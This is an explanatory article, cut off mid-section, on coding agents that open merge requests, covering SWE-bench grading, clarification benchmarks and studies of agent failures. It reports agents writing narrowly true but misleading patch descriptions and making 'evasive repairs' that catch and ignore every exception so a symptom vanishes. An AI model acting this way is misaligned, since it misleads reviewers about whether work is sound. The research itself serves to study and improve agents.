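# Autonomous coding agents that open merge requests: why early versions miss what the issue asked for

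## How a coding agent turns an issue into a merge request

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. The project usually also has a tracker, where users and developers file issues to report bugs or request changes. Whoever takes on an issue edits a copy of the code and submits the edits, called a patch, as a merge request (the hosting site GitHub calls it a pull request). Automatic checks, known as continuous integration (CI), build the software with the patch and run the project's tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what the test writers expected. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes, reads the merge request and decides whether to accept it.

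A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, edit and run code without a person directing each step. One person still writes the issue, and another reviews the patch. Early agents often produced patches that looked finished and passed the tests but missed the intent behind the issue. Intent here means what the people who filed or accepted the issue wanted to be true after the change, including what they never wrote down.

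### The loop of model, tools and results

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of the loop. At each step, the model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, and a command. The surrounding program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next thought and command.

*SWE-Master* (2026) formalizes the same loop. At step $k$, a model with parameters $\theta$ draws an action $a_k$ from a distribution $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$, where $h_k$ is the history of the run so far. The action combines reasoning with a tool call that navigates the files, edits them, or executes something such as a test. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as an error log or the contents of a file, which is added to the history. The run ends when the model issues a "submit" action or reaches a maximum number of steps. The full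 record is the trajectory, $\tau = \langle I, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_K \rangle$, where $I$ is the task as the agent received it.

So the choice of an action depends only on $\theta$ and $h_k$. A decision the maintainers made in a video call last spring can affect the patch only if training left some trace of it in the parameters or a tool call brought it into the history.

The history is also narrow, partly by design. SWE-agent's file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time. A search with more than 50 hits returned only advice to search more narrowly, and the system collapsed all but the last five outputs to a line each. These limits helped. On a subset of 300 issues, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with the 100-line window and 12.7% when it saw whole files. But the limits also mean that an agent may edit code without having seen the code around it.

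A submission may also be unfinished work. Yang and colleagues capped each run at four dollars, and when a run went over, the system submitted whatever edits the model had made.

### From issue to review

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides the runs of three agents into five phases: diagnosis, reproduction of the problem, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. If verification fails, the agent repeats the phases. An agent working on a merge request also has to take in the issue before these phases, and describe the patch, submit it and respond to review after them.

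In an invented example, a web shop's tracker contains this issue: "Users with a plus sign in their e-mail address cannot log in. For example, ana+shop@example.com gets 'No account found'."

A person assigns the issue to the agent, much as they would to a colleague, and the agent starts by reading. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, boots a virtual machine, clones the repository and, according to GitHub, reads related discussions and any custom instructions the project keeps. The shop has neither, so its agent starts from the two sentences above.

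Next the agent searches the code. It looks for the text "No account found" and arrives at the function that looks up accounts.

To reproduce the problem, it writes a script that types Ana's address into the login page, and the error appears. An address without a plus works. The agent's hypothesis is that the plus sign is the trouble. (Agents sometimes go ahead without this step. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a run in which the agent Prometheus failed to reproduce a bug in the code checker Pylint, formed a correct hypothesis from the source code anyway, and then hit a limit before it had implemented a patch.)

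The shop's agent then edits the code. It writes a small function that deletes the plus sign and everything after it up to the @ sign. It applies the function to the address on the login page before the page sends it, and to the stored addresses when the server compares them. Both addresses become ana@example.com, so they match.

To test its patch, the agent registers ana+shop@example.com and logs in. The test passes, and so do the older tests, none of which involves two addresses that differ only after the plus. Running code can catch errors. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how the agent Devin copied a line verbatim from an issue into the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The line used a variable that did not exist yet, so the test run failed and Devin corrected the file. But the shop's agent based its test on the same misreading as its patch, so running the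 test does not reveal the mistake.

The agent then writes the description: "Fixes login for e-mail addresses containing a plus sign. Adds a regression test. All tests pass." Each statement is true, at least narrowly. GitHub explains that Copilot pushes commits to a draft merge request and updates the description as it works, and that by default the project's CI runs only after a person approves it. When the agent finishes, it requests a review.

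Reviewers can ask the agent for further changes in their comments. On GitHub, each such request starts a new session, and the agent explored the repository afresh every time until the update described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025). Asking why the shop's patch shortens addresses will probably uncover the mistake, but a reviewer who sees passing tests and a tidy description may not ask.

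Real runs are messier than this. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia, 2025) collected 120 trajectories containing 2,822 model calls, an average of about 23.5 per run. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports that agents switch between phases often, in one case 188 times. It also found that runs resolving their issue almost always end in a validation phase, but the shop's agent ended in one too.

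### Three layers of intent

In the query part of a URL, a plus sign usually stands for a space, so a real plus must be encoded as %2B. The shop's login page sent Ana's address as she typed it, and the server decoded the plus as a space, looked for "ana shop@example.com" and found no account. The right fix is to encode the address before sending it, which takes about one line and leaves the addresses unchanged. After the agent's patch, ana@example.com and ana+shop@example.com both lead to the same account, whichever the database returns first. If each address had its own account, one of those accounts is now inaccessible.

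Whether the patch did what the issue asked for depends on how much one counts as asked. It helps to separate three layers.

The first is what the issue states: people with a plus in their address can log in. They can.

The second is what the issue implies. Ana expects to get into her own account, and everyone else expects login to keep working as before. The patch breaks this requirement, which no reporter would think to write down.

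The third is what the project's conventions require. Suppose the shop's developers build every URL with one shared helper that does the encoding, and want every change to login to come with a test on two accounts. A customer who reports a bug can't know these rules, and the patch follows neither.

The layers overlap. Some mail providers deliver both of Ana's addresses to one mailbox, so a shop could decide to treat the two addresses as one customer, and the agent's patch would then be defensible. The issue's two sentences don't show whether this shop does that, and the code may not show it either.

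Even the requirements stated in an issue can contradict each other. The sample issue in GitLab's *Developer Flow*, which the company presents as well crafted, asks for cursor-based pagination, a scheme in which the server marks where the last batch of results ended, but its acceptance criteria call for page numbers. The implementation plan sets the default page size at 5, while the criteria set it at 10. An agent cannot satisfy all of these requirements, so it has to choose between them. The same text appeared in the documentation of the feature's first version, *Issue to Merge Request Flow*.

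OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a real example of the third layer. A scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument, and ended by asking whether he was missing anything. The developers decided to deprecate the argument with a warning, though making it work would also have been reasonable. They settled the warning's wording in the merge request discussion, after the issue was filed, so an agent with only the issue and the code had no access to that discussion.

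At launch, GitHub claimed that related discussions and custom instructions let its agent understand "both the intent behind the task and the coding standards of the project". GitLab is more cautious and says its own agent "only knows what you tell it" or what it finds in the surrounding context. This better fits how the agents work, because a model can only infer intent that nobody recorded. GitLab's remedy is a file named AGENTS.md, where a project records "what isn't in the code" (GitLab, 2026), including its conventions, unusual commands and architectural decisions.

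### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most published figures on early agents come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the merge request that people wrote to resolve it. The benchmark splits that merge request into the code change, called the reference patch, and the tests that came with it.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but it does not see the tests. In Cognition's description of its own runs, when the agent stops, the grader resets the test files, in case the agent changed them, and saves all other edits as a patch. It then applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, adds the project's tests and runs them.

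The benchmark runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check whether the agent made the requested change. The pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without the reference patch, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The benchmark counts an issue as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the agent's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves.

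Whether the plus-sign patch counts as a success on the benchmark depends on the project's own fail-to-pass test. The patch passes if the test registers one account and logs in, but fails if the test registers Ana twice, with and without the plus. The stated layer of intent nearly always has a test. The implied layer has one only where somebody thought to write it, and many conventions, such as using the shared helper or keeping the change small, don't affect test results. A patch that passes is therefore called plausible, because it may still be incorrect.

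Tests also contain information that an issue lacks. Devin resolved 23% of 100 sampled tasks when Cognition gave it the final tests along with the issue, compared with 13.86% without the tests. Cognition warns against comparing the 23% figure with other SWE-bench results. Still, one would expect the tests to help, because they specify what the project wanted more exactly than the issue does, in one case down to the wording of an error message.

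SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the issues, three to each issue, and dropped an issue if any of the three found a serious fault in its description or tests. The company then selected 500 of the remaining issues. The best open-source set-up with its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these, against 16% of the original benchmark. The rate also rose within individual difficulty levels, so easier issues do not explain the whole gain. The grading rule and the information given to the agent stayed the same. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes that information as "what a repository maintainer would see". The agent does see the same files, but a maintainer also remembers old arguments and can ask the reporter a question.

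### The first products, and two senses of "early version"

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, announced Devin for the start-up Cognition on March 12, 2024. He claimed that it resolved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues without help (79 of a random sample of 570), compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. This result does not show how well Devin did on ordinary work, which the research lab Answer.AI later tested.

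GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in public preview on May 19, 2025, and recommended it for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases" (GitHub, 2025). The agent became generally available on September 25 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025). Its merge requests in Microsoft's public dotnet/runtime repository are an early record of its work. Until spring 2026, the agent always opened a merge request when people used it. GitHub then renamed it Copilot cloud agent and let people review its edits on a branch before opening one (GitHub, *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

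GitLab released its issue-to-merge-request feature as a beta in version 18.3 on August 21, 2025 (GitLab, 2025). The feature analysed the issue, opened a draft merge request, drew up a plan, wrote the code and updated the draft, always in that order. GitLab advertised the result as "production-ready code", but in its documentation it asked users to bring an issue "with clear requirements". The feature became the Developer Flow in version 18.6, according to the version history in GitLab's *Developer Flow*, and reached general availability in version 18.8, released on January 15, 2026 (GitLab, 2026). In May 2026, GitLab replaced the fixed order with a single loop in which the agent chooses its own tools and can also answer review comments.

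"Early version" can mean a system from 2024 or 2025 that ran the models of that time. It can also mean a new installation. Whatever model it runs, an agent is early in a project until someone has given it instructions, a working environment and suitable tasks. According to GitLab's current documentation, if a project needs particular tooling, the Developer Flow cannot install dependencies or run tests until someone configures the environment. GitLab warns that changes made without this setup are more likely to fail to build or pass tests. A newer model may fix the faults of a 2024 system, but it does not install a project's dependencies or write its AGENTS.md. A complaint about an agent's first week therefore needs to include which model it ran and what the team had set up.

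## What issues leave out, and why agents guess instead of asking

The web shop's agent never considered that other patches might also fit the issue about plus signs, so it had no reason to ask which one the shop wanted.

### What makes an issue ambiguous

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, define ambiguity by comparing two sets of programs. Let $R$ be the requirements in the text, and let $H$ be the set of all programs that meet them:

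$$H = \{h : h \vdash R\}$$

Here $h \vdash R$ means that program $h$ meets every requirement in $R$. Let $H^*$ be the set of programs that the people who wrote the text would accept. The text is ambiguous if $H^*$ is a proper subset of $H$, meaning that they would reject at least one program that fits the text. The paper's example is a function described as "Return list with elements incremented by a number." A program that adds 1 to each element fits this description, and so does one that adds 5.

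A text is incomplete if adding a missing requirement would shrink $H$ to $H^*$. Incompleteness is a special case of ambiguity. A text is inconsistent if $H$ is empty. GitLab's sample issue, which asked for both cursors and page numbers, is nearly inconsistent. No patch can satisfy an inconsistent issue, but an agent may keep trying, as Devin did with an impossible task in Answer.AI's tests.

This definition is very broad. Reporters don't write down everything they want, so nearly every issue could be met by some program they would reject. Most of these programs do no harm, because no competent developer would write them. SWE-bench annotators used a narrower test, which counts an issue as underspecified if it lacks information that an expert would need to solve it correctly.

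The plus-sign issue is ambiguous but probably not underspecified, because an expert who watched the request reach the server would see a space where the plus had been. Ana knows nothing about URLs, so she could not have told the agent this. The agent needed to investigate further, and asking her would not have replaced that work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's guess is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs $L$, and a question costs $c$. If the answer settles the matter, asking pays when

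$$pL > c$$

In an invented example, a wrong patch takes a maintainer 60 minutes to review and repair, and a question takes the reporter 5 minutes to answer. If the chance of guessing wrong is $p = 0.3$, guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. Asking saves time whenever $p$ is above $5/60$, or about 8%. If the wrong patch would pass review and cause ten hours of trouble, that threshold drops below 1%.

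Only a share $a$ of questions get a useful answer, so the condition becomes $apL > c$. With $a = 0.37$, roughly GPT-5's share in an experiment described below, the break-even point in the 60-minute case rises from 8% to about 23%, which is a fair argument against asking about every small doubt.

But several small doubts can together make a patch more likely wrong than right, even when each guess looks reasonably safe. An agent that faces four independent gaps and guesses each correctly 80% of the time gets all four right in only 41% of cases ($0.8^4$).

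The weak point of the calculation is $p$, which the agent has to estimate. The shop's agent would have estimated it near zero. An agent can also do the calculation correctly and still act against the result if its training or instructions give no weight to $L$, which is mostly other people's time.

### What the annotators found missing

OpenAI had annotators rate 1,699 SWE-bench issue statements from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant the gaps were bad enough to discard the issue. They flagged 38.3% of the statements as underspecified.

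An issue was flagged if even one of its three annotators rated it severe, which pushes this figure up. If each annotator had flagged 15% of issues at random, this rule would have flagged 39%. The annotators were also not necessarily experts in the projects, so they may have missed context that a maintainer would already know. OpenAI described the filtering as probably overzealous. The share of issues that would stop an expert is therefore likely to be smaller, but not negligible.

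Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) read the annotators' comments on 112 issues rated 2 or 3 and sorted the missing information into six categories. Implementation guidance was missing in 37% of the issues, external references in 15%, steps to reproduce the problem in 12%, and version or environment details in 3%. Of the other two categories, error information and expected behaviour, one was missing in 65% and the other in 33%, but the paper's table and discussion are inconsistent about which was which.

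They then removed information from SWE-bench Verified issues and gave the incomplete issues to an agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B. Across 700 such cases, its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues. To estimate how much each category mattered, they computed Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs according to what each adds on average. Error information had the highest value at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is tentative, but it makes sense for an agent because a stack trace often shows the file and line where the program failed. Success here meant passing the tests, so a maintainer who cares about the second and third layers of intent might well rank expected behaviour higher.

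The issues that passed OpenAI's filter also have gaps. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention. One task came from a merge request for the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues, but the agent received the text of only one. So "fully specified", when used to describe issues in experiments on SWE-bench Verified, means that the 2024 annotators judged them specified well enough.

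### Ambig-SWE: the same issues with and without questions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much questions help an agent that works on tracker issues. They had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified until an agent could grasp the general problem but, ideally, not solve it. Six models then worked on the issues in OpenHands, an open-source framework for agents, in three settings:

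- **Full:** the agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent got the shortened issue and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent got the shortened issue and could question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the complete issue, the discussion and the locations of the files that needed changes. It answered only from this material and otherwise replied, "I don't have that information." In the agent's prompt, the researchers said that the user was holding back details and instructed the agent to ask for them in no more than three messages. This didn't work on Qwen 3 Coder, so they added a phase in which that model could output only questions.

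| Model | Resolved in Interaction | Share of its Full result | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.6% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 54.9% | not stated | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.9% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27.8% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7.3% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 54% | 2.6 |

The resolve rates in this table are weighted averages. The paper splits each model's results by whether the agent learned the file locations, and the table combines the two groups. (One passage of the paper gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which does not fit this split.)

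All six models resolved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, and significantly fewer than in Full. The largest relative gain from interaction was 74%, which would, for example, raise an agent's share of resolved issues from 20% to about 35%.

Part of the gain may come from learning which files contain the bug, which users who report bugs rarely know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues where it learned the file locations and 37.9% of the others, though the comparison isn't clean because these were different issues. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained locations in only 12% of cases and depended on them less (67.2% with them, 60.8% without). Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with them, and its trajectories show it searching the code for locations it had already been given.

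The Hidden setting was also less difficult than intended, because Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. For instance, an agent that reproduces a bug can recover the error message that the shortened issue left out. This approach was expensive, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 on only 100 of the 500 issues in this setting.

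Qwen 3 Coder sometimes succeeded by relying on what it already knew. For an issue about two-digit years in dates, it recited internet and POSIX standards, decided that the project's cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a correct patch. It may have reasoned well, or it may have seen the project's fix in training. OpenAI's 2026 audit found a clearer case of a model recalling its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and while reasoning about one of them it mentioned a parameter, `edit_only`, that the tests required but the issue did not. The model remembered it from a later version of the web framework Django. A model won't have seen a private codebase in training, so its guesses there will probably fail more often than on this benchmark.

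The study has other limits. The shortened issues kept, on average, only about 18% of the originals' words. Real underspecified issues tend to contain more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts, so their gaps are smaller and probably harder to spot. The simulated user replied at once and never got annoyed, and the researchers acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. The newest models tested came out in 2025.

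### Noticing that something is missing

In Interaction, the prompt revealed that details were missing. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the original or the shortened issue at random and let it decide whether to ask. A model that asked at random would be right half the time. They tried three prompts, ranging from a neutral remark that the model could ask if anything was unclear to a warning that its success depended on having every detail.

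Only two models did well. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% accuracy with the strongest prompt (unrelated to its 89% in the table), and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% with the middle one. With the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened issues, and Sonnet 3.5 on 81%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked almost every time once the prompt encouraged it, including on about 93% or more of the complete issues. Deepseek-v2 got worse with more encouragement. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that spent longer reading the code before asking would have counted as a miss.

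That last restriction matters because many gaps only show up during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in software repositories and half in database queries. Each task hides three to five "blockers", such as a missing value, a vague instruction or two requirements that conflict. The agent can question a simulated human, who gives the missing information if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". In one check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

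The benchmark scores questions on recall (the share of blockers the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that hit a blocker). These combine into a single figure called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks fifty questions and uncovers four of five blockers, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

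With complete information, the models passed between 67.3% and 84.7% of the software tasks, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, GPT-5.4 passed 1.3%, GPT-5.3-Codex 2.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 9.4%. None of them asked about more than 36.2% of the blockers. The two GPT models asked too few questions, while only about a quarter of Opus's questions on these tasks were about a blocker.

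The drop is larger than it would be on ordinary issues, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. An agent also had to resolve every blocker in a task. If it has a 35% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in about 1.5% of attempts. So the pass rates don't show how often agents fail on ordinary issues. The recall figures are more informative, and they show that strong models from early 2026 missed most of the gaps.

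Agents also overlook some kinds of information more than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the trajectories of three coding agents with checklists of what each one should have established before it wrote code. All three covered the issue's intent and scope best. They did worse on code structure, where Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points and Codex 42.0%. Codex also covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data means. Code structure and the meaning of data are largely matters of project convention, the third layer of intent.

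### Why an agent started from a tracker tends not to ask

The prompt is the cause with the most direct evidence. In Ambig-SWE, the middle of three prompts cut Claude Sonnet 3.5's missed cases from 81% to 9% on the same issues. The prompt for the Hidden setting asked the agent to implement the necessary changes and listed five steps, from exploring the repository to considering edge cases. None of the steps was to check whether the issue made sense, and the models did not ask questions when given that prompt. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen 3 Coder ignored all three versions.

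Training probably contributes to the guessing. Wu and colleagues point out that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, usually pairs a complete programming problem with correct code. A model trained this way sees few examples in which the right response is a question. To test whether different examples would help, they had Google's Gemini rewrite problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent and write suitable clarifying questions, then fine-tuned models on the results. The share of responses that asked something rose by 40 percentage points, and the share with good questions rose by 30. The experiment shows that training can produce the habit of asking. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that commercial models guess because their training data lacks such examples. Rewards for confident answers may also encourage guessing.

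Benchmarks may also encourage guessing, though less directly. Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asks about it first. In SWE-bench, the agent has nobody to ask. A run that ends with a question produces no patch and scores zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better. Companies reported SWE-bench Verified scores at nearly every model release, and this probably influenced how they trained their models, though nobody outside the companies can check. When Trinh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward good questions, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between software and database work.

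The way people use these agents also favors guessing. Someone assigns an issue and turns to other work, and the reporter may be a stranger who filed it months ago. The wait for an answer makes $c$ large in the earlier calculation. An agent that asks may deliver nothing until next week, when a guess would have produced something to review within the hour. Some systems avoid the choice by declining vague issues. Asking is more practical for a chat assistant because the person who made the request is still at the keyboard. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes one that withholds its code until a classifier rates the request clear enough.

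This last explanation is an inference from how the products work, and none of these experiments varied how long an answer took. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because HiL-Bench's simulated human replied immediately and the agents still failed to ask about most of the blockers. Faster answers would reduce the delay caused by asking, but they would not help an agent that hasn't noticed that information is missing.

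### Training and testing better questions

It is easy to teach a model to ask more questions, but asking more doesn't help much by itself. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, solely to question the user before a separate agent starts coding. They scored its questions directly, because running the whole coding agent to score each set would have taken too much computation. The score gave equal weight to four properties: whether the issue already contained the answer, whether the questions were generic or repetitive, whether a user could answer them, and whether they targeted the kinds of information that had mattered most in the earlier Shapley analysis.

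The test used 250 issues with information removed. The coding agent solved 22.4% of them without any questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. With complete issues, it solved 41.6%. The difference between GPT-5 and CLARITI is three issues, so their success rates are best regarded as equal. CLARITI's more convincing advantage is that it asked fewer questions.

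When the training reward ignored whether users could answer the questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions at all. A user can share a stack trace or a Python version, but probably can't say in what order the software's internal components run. Even after the full training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the original issue, about the same as for GPT-5. This standard is strict, since a real user may know things the original issue didn't mention. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI made the better choice and asked no questions.

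*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested clarification on 750 short, self-contained programming problems. Each problem had three variants, made by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems and 9% of the ambiguous ones. Vague terms lowered the solve rate most, to 6.7%. An agent may ask when a detail is plainly missing, but a phrase such as "clean up the list" already seems to contain an instruction.

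The drop from 89% to 9% is much larger than the drop from 43.8% to 23.7% on repository issues. The experiments used different models and removed different things, but one likely reason is that a short problem comes with no codebase to search for the answer.

ClarEval also compared eleven agents in conversations with a scripted user, after encouraging the agents to ask clarifying questions. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns, because it tended to put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. It would ask about the data type, wait for the reply, and only then find that it also needed the sort order. On an issue tracker, where each reply might take a day, the extra turns would add considerable delay.

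*CONTRA* (October 2026) goes back to the two sets of programs and selects only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. It needs some of this selectivity because an older system, ClarifyGPT, generated questions wherever several sampled programs behaved differently, and asked many unnecessary ones. With all four models tested (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), CONTRA had the best balance of precision and recall among the methods compared. It also beat the agents Claude Code and OpenHands under the same conditions, which suggests that the agents people use still have room for improvement. The test again used programming problems, with no repository to explore.

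### Results on the models of late 2026

The newest evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 100 freelance software jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks with an incomplete first request. The agent questions a simulated client until the agent is ready to start, then builds the software without further help. It also answers a quiz on what the client wanted, in a separate run from the same starting point so that the quiz can't influence the software.

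GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67 of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. The weakest of the nine models passed 39. Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz, so some requirements were still missing or misunderstood when it stopped asking questions. It presumably failed to implement others that it could explain, since a single failed acceptance test was enough to fail a task. Across the nine models, quiz scores and pass rates had a correlation of 0.89. Stronger models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how many failures better questions would have prevented.

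These tasks involve new software, whereas the code in an existing project gives an agent more clues about an issue. More importantly, the instructions required the agents to clarify critical details, so their results can't show whether Astra or Opus 5 would ask on their own when a tracker issue is vague. HiL-Bench left that decision to the agent, but it tested models available by April 2026.

An agent that must ask every question before it starts work also has to anticipate requirements that would come up later. In the Upwork conversations where clients added requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of those additions came in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

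## How agents choose the wrong place or the wrong kind of fix

An agent that has interpreted an issue correctly still has to find the code responsible. The web shop's agent changed how the shop compares addresses, but the fault was in how the login page sent them.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed catalogue of such mistakes. It covers three systems that had attempted all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and Tools Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of finding the code, repairing it and testing the result. All three ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and each resolved between 49% and 53% of the issues. The researchers randomly sampled 150 of the 329 issues that at least one system failed to resolve, and two annotators read each case independently. The team recorded 342 failures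 of 25 kinds, with substantial agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.72 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### From the issue text to the first edit

Agents tend to take their first search terms from the issue. Given an issue about the short form of Pylint's "verbose" option, one agent searched for "verbose" several times, got back documentation, configuration files and checker code, and edited a file that describes the options. The bug was in three other files, which process command-line arguments. Such a trajectory can look diligent because the agent opens many files, even though every query is a variation on a word the reporter used.

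Code in the issue can mislead an agent in the same way. A Django reporter showed a form field class that failed to enforce its required subfields. The agent patched that class and never opened the file where the fix belonged. A scikit-learn reporter proposed a new argument for the function that wraps the output. The system followed the proposal, although the problem was that the library converted its inputs too early. A reporter who describes a symptom exactly may still be guessing at its cause. But reporters' suggestions are often right, and an agent that discounted all of them would waste a lot of time.

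Agentless, which follows fixed steps, had the most trouble with wrong locations, which appeared in 51.3% of its failed issues. For the two agents, about 40% of failures on easy issues happened while locating the code to change. On harder issues, failures shifted to later stages, where the agent tests and revises its patch.

After the search, a careful agent writes a script to reproduce the bug, but the script often crashes for some other reason. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *Beyond Final Code*, extracted the Python errors from 3,977 trajectories of eight agents on the same 500 issues. The most common error was a missing module, with 1,053 occurrences, and agents usually got past it. Violations of database constraints were harder to fix, and at least half of them recurred within the same task. Runs with one or two errors resolved 58.6% of their issues, compared with 54.4% for runs with none,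 but the rate fell to 22.6% for runs with more than 20. Hard issues probably produce more errors, so the errors may not have caused the failures. Still, an agent learns little about the bug by spending thirty steps repairing a test database.

A script can also run without errors and still not reproduce the bug. Bouzenia found that OpenHands sometimes wrote a reproduction test without checking that it revealed the bug. The sign of this in the trajectory is a first edit with no failing test before it.

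The agent often states its hypothesis in a single sentence of its reasoning, then bases its first edit on it. It tends to skip any check that could distinguish between two explanations, such as looking at the address the web shop's server received.

### Silencing the symptom where the error appears

When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress that ends at the line that failed. That last line is the easiest place to edit. In SymPy, a function crashed when it asked for the first element of an empty tuple. The agent changed the file where the crash happened to handle the error. The proper fix was a check in another file, in the function that had passed the empty tuple along.

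A cruder example involves Django, which exports objects faster by fetching only the identifiers of related objects. This shortcut conflicted with a project's custom query and raised an error. The agent wrapped the shortcut in a block that catches and ignores every exception. The export no longer crashed on that line, but the conflict remained, and the block would also hide any unrelated error raised there. Liu and colleagues call this evasive repair.

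Adding a guard to the line that fails is sometimes correct, for example when users can legitimately supply an empty list. An agent can only tell whether the guard is correct by tracing the value back to its source. The agent's own script doesn't require this, because it only checks whether the error is gone.

Newer agents can make a subtler version of this mistake. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, studied agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. One task in Google's Firebase library called for refreshing authentication tokens ahead of time, but the agent wrote code that retried requests after they failed.

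### Fixing one of several affected places

Suppose the shop's agent had found the missing encoding and corrected the login page. If the password-reset page builds its URL the same way, Ana will still be locked out when she forgets her password. The issue mentions only login, so a search for its words doesn't lead to the reset page.

Liu and colleagues found agents that changed one class but not its parent class, or updated only one of several components that had to stay consistent. They also found that OpenHands, Agentless and Tools Claude each resolved 55% to 58% of issues when the reference patch changed one file. When it changed several files, OpenHands resolved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools Claude 11.3%.

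Issues that span several files are presumably harder in other ways too, so places the agent failed to edit can't account for the whole drop. The reference patch also isn't the only valid one. Agentless resolved 13 issues for which the developers had edited several files, and it edited only one file in 12 of them. Some of those patches may be neater than the developers', and others may have missed a case that no test covers.

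A patch can also change the right code but fix the problem for only some of the people affected. Django's password-reset links stayed valid after a user changed their email address. The agent's patch read the user's `email` field, but projects built on Django can give that field another name. The agent did not use Django's existing method for finding that name, `get_email_field_name()`.

### Rewriting something the project already provides

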